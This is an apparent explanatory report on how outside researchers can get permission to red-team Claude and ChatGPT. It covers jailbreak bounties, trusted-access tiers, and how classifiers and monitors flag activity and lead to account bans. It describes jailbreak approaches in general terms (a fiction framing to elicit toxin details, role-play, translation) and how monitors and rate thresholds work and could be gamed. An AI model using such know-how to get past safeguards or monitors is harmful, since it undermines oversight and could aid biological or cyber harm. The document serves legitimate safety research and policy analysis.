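Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is for people who study AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Applicants describe their team and topic, and Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. Successful applicants usually receive $1,000 in API credits. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, so it doesn't reply to the people it turns down.

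The credits Anthropic gives researchers work only on its standard public models and do not exempt recipients from the usage policy. On its help page, Anthropic tells red-teamers who want to avoid being flagged that its Trust & Safety team will follow standard procedures if an organisation's prompts break the rules often enough. Anthropic says it does this to keep a free, high-volume programme sustainable. A researcher's account may therefore be closed for carrying out a jailbreak study that another team at Anthropic supported with credits.

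Anthropic advises research groups with many members to apply once and share the credits through a single organisation account. The whole group could lose access because of one member's jailbreak prompts, although the other members' ordinary prompts would lower the group's overall violation rate.

Researchers can get an exemption only if they already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee must start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, the researcher's account "will be appropriately labeled". Anthropic publishes no criteria or decision time for this process. It also doesn't explain whether the label stops automated flags or only helps a human reviewer interpret them, which matters to anyone running thousands of prompts overnight. Because researchers need a contact inside the company they want to test, the process probably favours people whose work Anthropic's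 staff already like.

A few government testers get much more access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attack prototypes of new safeguards before launch and gave them several versions of its models, including some with no safeguards at all. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of such partnerships, and researchers can't request them through the credits programme.

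### Paid jailbreaking under a non-disclosure agreement

The one clear way for an outsider without contacts at Anthropic to get permission to jailbreak Claude is to join the company's paid bounty. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms. Anthropic runs the bounty through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people who report flaws, and accepts applications at any time.

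Participants attack the Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to block dangerous answers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of prompts. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biological questions and grades each technique by how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with up to $15,000 in its earlier bounty.

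Accepted testers create a separate account with an email address from HackerOne. They also get free use of a "model alias" with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public system, which they may use only for authorised red teaming. This arrangement should make it easy for Anthropic to tell a participant's attacks from a criminal's. Anthropic may still monitor the accounts, since one of the bounty's stated aims is to test its monitoring.

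In return for this permission, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the bounty exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

These terms are much stricter than the ones for ordinary software flaws. In its public security bounty, Anthropic says it supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose" what they find, though it asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for its written confirmation. There is a decent argument for treating jailbreaks differently, because a slightly altered jailbreak may keep working, possibly on other companies' models too, whereas a patch usually closes a software flaw for good. The questions in the jailbreak bounty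 also concern biological weapons. The argument is much weaker for a technique that no longer works anywhere, but the agreement covers those techniques too.

OpenAI has a similar programme, the Bio Bounty. In July 2026, the company turned a bounty for a single model, GPT-5.5, into this continuing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

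To win the full reward in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a tester had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. OpenAI also invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers, so applicants were competing with testers it already knew.

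Applicants to OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also had to submit a 150-word plan, but the July 2026 announcement doesn't mention one. Without a plan, applying is quicker, but OpenAI has less to compare a tester's later activity against.

### Reports that anyone can send

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It covers flaws such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read, to make the agent leak data or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The programme also rewards people who find leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information or ways to evade account restrictions and bans.

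Some of this exclusion is sensible, since nobody needs to pay for a prompt that makes ChatGPT swear or repeat something from a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. But it sends people with more serious jailbreaks to its private bounties, which require an application and cover only certain types of harm.

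Anthropic accepts some jailbreak reports from people outside its paid bounty. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced another HackerOne programme, this one for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

The second programme followed a dispute over a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

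Anthropic says that in its tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, a fairly minor finding took two products off the market for more than two weeks. Developers who remember this will want to learn about jailbreaks early and have some control over when other people learn about them.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It measures how much new capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. On the last measure, a technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating. This is reasonable as a measure of danger, but the scale doesn't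 count what users and other researchers learn from publication.

A form for reporting jailbreaks does not give people permission to look for them. Someone who finds one on an ordinary account has probably broken the usage policy in the process.

### Anthropic's tiers for security work

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it said it expected to block penetration testing and exploit development "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Its Cyber Verification Program, for security work on other systems, provides such controls for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

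The programme originally had a single level of access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September letter that its recipient published, unblocked basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work for one organisation's account. On October 6 Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers.

**Defense Access** is the lowest tier and the only one individuals can apply for. It covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. They must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer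 allow long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

**Red Team Access** adds penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. The evidence that Anthropic wants depends on the applicant:

- An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability.
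- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a client reference or redacted document from the past year.
- A company's in-house red team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a current security certificate, as well as evidence of its own skills.
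- A government red team has to name its lead, give its approximate size, and show certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

All applicants must also confirm that they carry out background checks, use devices that their organisation controls, and restrict outgoing network traffic. Restricting traffic could prevent accidents like those of summer 2026, but Anthropic relies on applicants' word that they do it. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

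**Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and is limited to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time for a decision.

Even the highest tier loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place, and Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Under the programme's terms, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for client work.

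The tiers don't suit people who work alone. Anthropic names bug bounty hunters among the users of Defense Access. Many of them need to develop exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, but Anthropic puts exploit development in a tier closed to individuals. A freelancer who sets up a company might qualify for Red Team Access if the company has a vulnerability credit in its own name. Without such a credential, the company would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester.

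### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates the programme's two current tiers, Blue and Red, to August.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) illustrates how much an access tier can change what a user is able to do. In one example, a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or the system flags the chat. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of vetted users, carries out the attack on a test system.

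The Blue tier is for defensive work and open to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. The Red tier covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have access as an exception. Members of either tier may test only systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, which rules out OpenAI's own models unless OpenAI agrees.

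Individuals face stricter technical requirements at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, its Advanced Account Security setting and a physical security key, and then checks their identity. If they turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key, they can lose access and have to apply again. These rules make accounts harder to steal, but they also mean some expense and inconvenience for honest users.

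People who fail the identity check may never learn why. OpenAI lists common causes, such as a blurry document or details that don't match the account, but its support staff can't override a decision or "provide details about the checks behind the result". In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes passing the identity check and still being told that the account might be ineligible. Support reportedly couldn't find out what was wrong. The same user had got into Anthropic's programme instantly. A single complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it fits OpenAI's description of what support can do.

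Organisations apply through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, where they agree to answer further questions before and after they are admitted. They also sign an addendum, which OpenAI published under the programme's old name, promising that their application is accurate and that they will report any material change. They may give access only to their own staff, and OpenAI may suspend that access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary for safety or its business.

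They also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. Because the addendum makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials, a firm whose credentials are stolen could plausibly face a large bill. A big security company can insure against this, but a three-person research group may decide not to sign.

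Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) contrasted OpenAI's fairly wide access with Anthropic's, which gave only about 40 organisations its Mythos Preview model. The positions have since partly reversed for individuals. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models but gives individual members only the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

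### OpenAI's access for biologists

OpenAI also loosens safeguards for biologists at selected customer institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Individuals can't apply on their own. Institutions must have a service agreement and request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use biology, but OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and it continues to block material associated with weapons and to monitor for abuse.

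Organisations can also apply online through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must show that the applicant has authority to act for them and that the research fits their mission. The terms mention controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access. Members must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. They also take on a duty, similar to the one in the cyber addendum, to cover third-party claims.

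The approved uses include vaccine development, public health and biosecurity. A biosecurity group might argue that these cover testing the model's own safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't mention such tests, and relying on this reading would be risky for the group.

OpenAI has a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for it since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an additional plan for academic labs, available only at US universities.

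### The programmes compared

The table compares the main terms. A dash means that the developer's programme page gives no specific rule.

| Programme | Who may apply | Proof | What it permits | Confidentiality | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: External Researcher Access | Researchers on priority safety topics | Description of team and topic | Free credits, no exemption | — | Monthly review |
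| Anthropic: labelled account | Close collaborators of staff | Internal approval | Exemption from the usage policy | — | — |
| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone, by application | — | Jailbreaking through a separate account | Non-disclosure agreement | Rolling |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; business details for organisations | Fewer blocks on defensive security work | — | Two days |
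| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Professional evidence and security controls | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | — | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems | Highest-risk authorised security testing | — | No target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity check and security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some models | — | — |
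| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned use | Fewer refusals on more models; specialised cyber models | — | — |
| OpenAI: biology access | Organisations | Affiliation, authority and research purpose | More detailed biology answers | — | — |
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Anyone, by application | Name, affiliation and experience | Jailbreaking with set biology questions | Non-disclosure agreement | Rolling |
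| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Evidence of the flaw | Rewards for agent and account flaws, not jailbreaks | — | — |

### Who falls between the programmes

Suppose someone with no employer wants to study jailbreaks on Claude and ChatGPT and publish the results. Anthropic might give this person credits, but not an exemption. Its bounty would allow the attacks but forbid publishing the results without consent. Defense Access wouldn't help, because it leaves the ban on jailbreaking Claude in place. At OpenAI, the Bio Bounty also requires confidentiality, the public bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the usage policy forbids unsolicited safety testing. The researcher could then only ask for a special exception or use an ordinary account and risk losing it.

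Universities can apply for Anthropic's security tiers as organisations, so a computer science department with a suitable testing team could get Red Team Access. That access would still not permit the department to jailbreak Claude. For professors, as for anyone else, the best chance of an exemption is through a personal contact at Anthropic.

Access also depends on the subject of the research. Both private bounties concentrate on biology, and Anthropic's newer HackerOne programme covers cyberattacks. Neither company has a standing programme designed for testing, for example, whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or refuses fewer dangerous requests in Swahili than in English. Location can also be an obstacle. Anthropic gives no research credits in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

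The number of applications, which Anthropic cites, explains why it can't closely examine every request for credits. It's a less convincing reason not to offer an exemption that independent researchers can apply for, because Anthropic already aims to vet individuals for Defense Access within two days. An identity check can't prove that a jailbreaker or a malware analyst means well, but Anthropic accepts the analyst and continues to monitor the account. The case for secrecy is strong when a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon, but much weaker for a study of how often a model refuses the same question in different languages, which also needs permission.

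## How activity is flagged and what happens to the account

A researcher who can't get an exemption may test on an ordinary account anyway. Suppose they try a jailbreak on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They write a scene from a novel in which a chemist explains how to produce more of a toxin, and ask the model to fill in the technical details. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests like this, but the jailbreak works and the model begins to answer. Safeguards outside the model then determine whether the researcher sees that answer, and what happens to the account depends partly on what else they have sent recently.

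### From the request to a block

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a two-stage monitor that scans every conversation. First, a fast classifier decides whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the text goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner compares the model's answer with a list of threat categories and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk one. OpenAI lists improving a method for growing a toxin as an example of what it restricts, so the reasoner would probably block an answer to the researcher's request.

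For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which analyze patterns of numbers inside the model as it generates text. If the classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check tests whether it is harmful. The system then resumes or stops the answer based on the result.

This monitor covers only a few subjects. A tester studying threats of violence would encounter other tools, which OpenAI lists without much detail. They include blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known material.

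Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and can run several at once, each looking for one type of harm (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). They have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalising harmless users. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from answering. It can also steer Claude towards a safer answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that the model receives along with the user's message. A tester could easily miss these interventions and attribute a refusal to Claude's training when a classifier caused it.

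OpenAI's users get slightly more explanation. On a help page for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, followed by either the answer or the message "This content can't be shown". Neither message means OpenAI has decided the user broke its rules. Anthropic likewise says in its usage policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

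The red-teamers OpenAI invites can see much more than the researcher with the toxin scene, who has to guess which safeguard stopped it. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards through a special API that showed them how different stages of the system had responded to each attack. OpenAI says this let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have.

Testers who work with AI agents may also trigger a second monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by the model instead of the user. It scans Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission, and can pause or end the conversation. A study designed to provoke such behaviour could set off the monitor even if every prompt was allowed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may interrupt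 legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### How often the safeguards are wrong

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The results appear in OpenAI's system card, alongside those for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
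| Allowed, of the harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra still let through about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. It also refused nearly one in twenty harmless requests, compared with one in a hundred for Sol. SecureBio counted as refusals both outright blocks and answers that a panel of AI models judged too empty to be useful, so these error rates don't separate the classifiers' mistakes from the model's own.

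An older figure for a monitor alone comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* cites OpenAI's result of 84% on one set of test inputs, and adds that sophisticated users may get past the safeguards more often than such tests suggest.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 biology requests is dangerous and that a classifier has the error rates SecureBio found for Astra as a whole. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 83 of the 100 dangerous ones. It would also flag about 4,700 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The real proportion could be much higher, since ordinary biology questions are probably easier to classify than test questions. But a developer that banned people after a single flag would risk banning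 many biologists who had asked harmless questions.

In cybersecurity, many refusals of useful work are deliberate. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that defenders need, with and without Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access tier for defensive work. With ordinary access, Astra completed 7.4% of the cyber red-teaming tasks, compared with 76.9% under Blue. For writing code to prove that a vulnerability is exploitable, the figures were 2.4% and 92%. A security tester on an ordinary account may therefore be blocked many times even when the classifiers and the model apply OpenAI's rules correctly.

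OpenAI also says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on previous models, with some added friction for harmless users. This figure is less informative, because a filter that blocked far more legitimate work could produce the same increase in "potentially harmful" activity blocked.

### When flags accumulate

OpenAI worries more about someone who repeatedly asks for dangerous help than about one dangerous answer getting through. It expects that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems specific to their work, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow them down. This is a sensible way to deal with attackers, but red-teamers also make repeated requests, often sending hundreds of versions of one prompt.

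Under the system OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, an account that sends many risky biology or cybersecurity requests can face extra checks on everything it sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to either subject. OpenAI planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so activity in one could slow down the other. The checks are temporary, but new risky requests can extend them.

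Similarly, Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, then return to normal after a period with few or no violations. It acknowledges that these systems can flag acceptable use and miss real violations.

With Astra, OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gives its monitors more context to examine for those accounts.

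These measures can spoil a study because, after a few hundred jailbreak attempts, a tester may be measuring a stricter system than most people use. Refusal rates from early and late in the study might then not be comparable. Repeating a fixed set of harmless questions throughout the study would help reveal a change. Opening a second account for comparison would be riskier, since Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around its guardrails.

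OpenAI's earlier approach, in early 2026, was to send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. A tester who didn't check which model had replied could have published results about the wrong one. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that API logs would show the switch, that notices in its products were coming, and that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

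With GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI stopped switching models and began blocking individual messages in some settings, but it also introduced new thresholds for accounts and users. The account-wide checks for GPT-5.6 and the stricter treatment of some Astra users came later. A tester's history therefore still affects how OpenAI handles their later requests.

Anthropic monitors possible cyberattacks and Claude's use of computers with a technique called hierarchical summarisation. It condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across the account. This can reveal an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces, as the Chinese espionage group did in 2025. It could also count against a red-teamer if a summary kept the dangerous request but left out the explanation that it was a test.

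### Who reviews the account

Once an account passes a threshold, OpenAI may analyze it further with automated tools and, "in certain cases", review it manually. OpenAI looks for malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits or to get usable instructions for restricted biology.

OpenAI's April 2026 statement about preventing violence describes a larger role for human reviewers. When its systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, ask for a more detailed review, or dismiss the flag. OpenAI says human review is important because automated systems can miss intent and nuance.

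These descriptions don't quite match, since human review seems routine in one and occasional in the other, perhaps because the first concerns biology and cybersecurity and the second concerns violence. Either way, a tester can't assume that someone at OpenAI has read their prompts before a restriction takes effect. OpenAI also doesn't say that its reviewers compare those prompts with any plan the tester gave it in advance.

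Anthropic also combines automated systems with human review, but doesn't say when a person becomes involved. This matters more to researchers than the exact design of the classifier, because a person can notice that 500 prompts differ by only one word and recognise an experiment, or at least ask about it.

### Warnings, restrictions and bans

The most specific timetable is in OpenAI's API documentation on hazardous information, which currently concerns biology and chemistry. Although the documentation refers to GPT-5, a June 2026 version, OpenAI's *Safety checks*, gave the process the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward". It has three steps:

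1. OpenAI sorts an organisation's requests into levels of risk.
2. If the organisation repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

For a red-teaming group, the second step is the time to stop the test and contact OpenAI. The group could lose its access if OpenAI's email goes to whoever pays the bill and sits unread for a week.

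The process for security work is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its specialised cyber models, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access as soon as suspicious activity passes its thresholds. The document also mentions seven days, but this appears to be how long the restriction lasts, since it tells users to contact support if they need access back sooner. A security tester may therefore lose access for a week without the week's warning that a biology tester may get.

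OpenAI also lists milder responses for Astra, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for trusted access, and the loss of advanced biology or cyber capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts in more serious cases. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. Its remedy is to expand trusted access, but this access doesn't cover jailbreaking OpenAI's own models.

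If OpenAI finds a serious enough violation on one account, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic forbids banned users from getting around a ban with a new or existing account, and forbids other users from giving them access. A colleague who lends a banned researcher a login could therefore be breaking Anthropic's rules too.

*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* expresses doubt that bans are effective, because offenders can use several accounts. If that's right, bans do the most damage to honest people, such as academics who publish under their own names and can't easily return under another. A criminal with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another key.

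### One user or everyone

A developer may be able to see only which organisation sent a request. To identify the person behind it, OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that API customers whose products serve individual users attach a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't directly reveal who the person is.

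For cyber models, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation if it doesn't give each user an identifier. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI apparently meant identifiers for companies with many customers, but a laboratory could give one to each researcher.

When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it may block their identifier completely, and it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Its documentation for cyber models describes suspensions of individual users as temporary, so this permanent block seems to belong to the separate process for biology and chemistry. A researcher blocked by mistake would need a new identifier, but OpenAI tells organisations to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. The researcher's laboratory would therefore have to keep them out or ask OpenAI for an exception.

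Even with identifiers, repeated violations can cost the whole organisation its access. They reduce the risk to colleagues without removing it.

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that customers keep an ID for each API call and consider assigning IDs to users, so they can find the person responsible for a violation. This helps an organisation investigate its own members, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to penalising only the person responsible.

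Anthropic generally bases its warnings to API customers on violations "across their entire API account", according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It may also put an organisation on hold while a member's personal account remains in good standing. The member sees the hold after logging in and can request a review.

An organisation-wide suspension can affect many people. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites a Tom's Hardware report that Belo, an Argentine startup, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts after what the company described as a vague notice. This evidence is second-hand and gives only one side, so it doesn't show whether the suspension was justified. The same article compares Anthropic's statements and finds no general promise to warn businesses before suspending them.

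### Ten researchers on one account

Anthropic acts when an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". These thresholds also apply to research groups that follow Anthropic's advice to share one account.

Ten researchers share an account, and each sends 2,000 requests in a month. Nine study harmless topics such as arithmetic and translation. The tenth studies jailbreaks, and all of that person's requests are adversarial. If the classifiers flag every adversarial request and nothing else, the account's violation rate is 2,000 out of 20,000, or 10%.

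If the developer acts at a violation rate of 5%, all ten researchers may lose access because of one person's tests. If it acts at 20%, the shared account is safe, and the researcher running the jailbreak study is better off than they would be on a separate account, where their violation rate would be 100%. Sharing an account could therefore protect the red-teamer or harm the other nine, depending on the threshold, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

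Classifier errors would change the result. Suppose the classifiers caught 82.9% of the adversarial requests and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others, as in SecureBio's test of Astra. They would then flag 1,658 of the tenth researcher's requests and 846 from the other nine, or about 12.5% of all requests. A third of the flags would come from people who weren't testing the safeguards. The 4.7% rate is probably too high for arithmetic and translation, but it could be realistic for a group of biologists.

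A threshold based only on a rate would also be easy to manipulate. The group could reduce its rate from 10% to 5% by sending another 20,000 harmless requests, even if it sent just as many jailbreaks. An attacker could do the same, so a developer would probably also want to consider the number and severity of violations. Sharing an account would then give a red-teamer much less protection.

If the group used OpenAI's models with a safety identifier for each person, the 2,000 flags would all belong to one identifier. OpenAI could restrict that researcher and leave the other nine alone, though it wouldn't have to. On Anthropic's platform, the safest choice for the other nine is to keep the jailbreak study off their account. The researcher running it could use a separate account and tell Anthropic why, but would still need Anthropic's permission for the tests.

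### What researchers can't find out

Neither company publishes the figures a research group would need to calculate its own risk. Anthropic doesn't say what violation rate leads to a warning or a suspension, over what period it measures the rate, or whether a severe violation counts for more than a mild one. OpenAI doesn't define the "high thresholds" in its API documentation, and says its thresholds vary between products and will keep changing.

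Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since someone who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. OpenAI also leaves details out of its public safety reports if they might help attackers. A developer could still give approved researchers a limit that applied only to their project, which would reveal little about how it handles everyone else.

It's harder to see why the review process has to be so obscure. OpenAI says its reviewers are trained and work under confidentiality rules, but it doesn't say whether they are employees or contractors, whether any of them know how red teaming works, or what proportion of penalties a person approves before they take effect. Anthropic doesn't publish these details either. Publishing them would help an attacker very little.

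Researchers may not learn what they did wrong. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for programmers, the record of an enforcement case identifies the user or other entity involved and labels the notice as a "warning" or a "deactivation". The record also has a field for the reason, which OpenAI can leave empty.

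## Checking flagged activity against a stated research plan

Red-teamers who worry about losing an account can tell the developer in advance what they plan to do. If a classifier later flags their prompts, a reviewer could compare the activity with the plan. The comparison can settle narrow points, such as whether a session used the agreed model or fell on an agreed date, but not whether the tester means well. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a procedure for this comparison, or any figure for how often it gives the right answer.

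Both companies ask applicants to describe their work, and both reserve the right to act if someone uses the access for something else. The usefulness of those descriptions to a reviewer depends on how specific they are and whether the reviewer sees them.

### What a plan needs to contain

OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one account, has the closest thing to a standard form for research plans. Under its *Red Teaming* policy, customers need approval before they try to jailbreak a model, because most developers' terms don't allow it. They email OpenRouter a description of the research, the models and providers they will test, the types of adversarial technique they will use, and the expected timeline. OpenRouter usually decides within five business days and can refuse. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to a model, a provider or the whole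 platform.

The model and time of each request are easy to check because the log records them, and software could compare them with the plan. The technique is harder to check because a person or another classifier has to read the prompts. The log doesn't show the purpose of the research unless the tester discusses it with the model.

OpenRouter's list also leaves out who will run the tests, which API keys they will use and roughly how many prompts they will send. A plan without the names and keys can't help a reviewer distinguish the researcher from someone who stole the account and sent jailbreaks during the planned month.

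The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates the scope, which defines what testers will test, from the rules of engagement, which cover how they will test it. A plan for red-teaming a model needs both. The table gives invented examples of wording that a reviewer could and couldn't use to check flagged activity.

| Part of the plan | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
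|---|---|---|
| People and accounts | "Our lab" | Two named researchers, each with their own API key |
| Model | "Leading models" | One named model, through the API |
| Subject | "AI safety" | Refusals on 40 biology questions |
| Methods | "Adversarial prompting" | Role-play, and translation into Swahili |
| Volume | "As needed" | Up to 3,000 prompts |
| Dates | "This summer" | June 1 to June 30 |
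| Tools | "Standard setup" | No web access and no code execution |

The row on tools matters because the accidents of summer 2026 happened when AI agents could reach real systems. If a plan rules out web access but the log records an agent browsing, the problem is urgent even if the tester is honest.

A tester might also promise in the plan to delete dangerous answers after scoring them. Deleting them is a large part of what makes research responsible, but it happens on the tester's own computer, where the developer can't check it.

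### Who holds the plan and who reads it

In the September 2026 approval letter from its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic told the applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards on one organisation's account "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". Anthropic also said it would continue to monitor the account, and could narrow or revoke the adjustment if it determined that the activity fell outside the approved use cases.

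To use that power, Anthropic would have to compare what the customer did with what they had said they would do. Anthropic doesn't explain in the letter how it would do this, or whether it would ask the customer about a mismatch before acting. It also doesn't repeat the use cases in the letter, so a recipient who had forgotten the wording would have to find the application. Anthropic now lets applicants download a PDF of their application and terms, which they would be wise to do before any dispute starts.

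Since the programme's October revision, Anthropic has mostly defined permitted work by tier. It still asks applicants to describe what their team does and how they will use Claude, but it tells approved users who run into blocks to check that the work falls within their tier. A tier is easier to enforce than thousands of individual descriptions because every member gets the same list of permitted work, but it provides less information about any one project. For example, a firm in Red Team Access may develop exploits, so exploit code on its account fits the tier whether the target server belongs to a client or a stranger.

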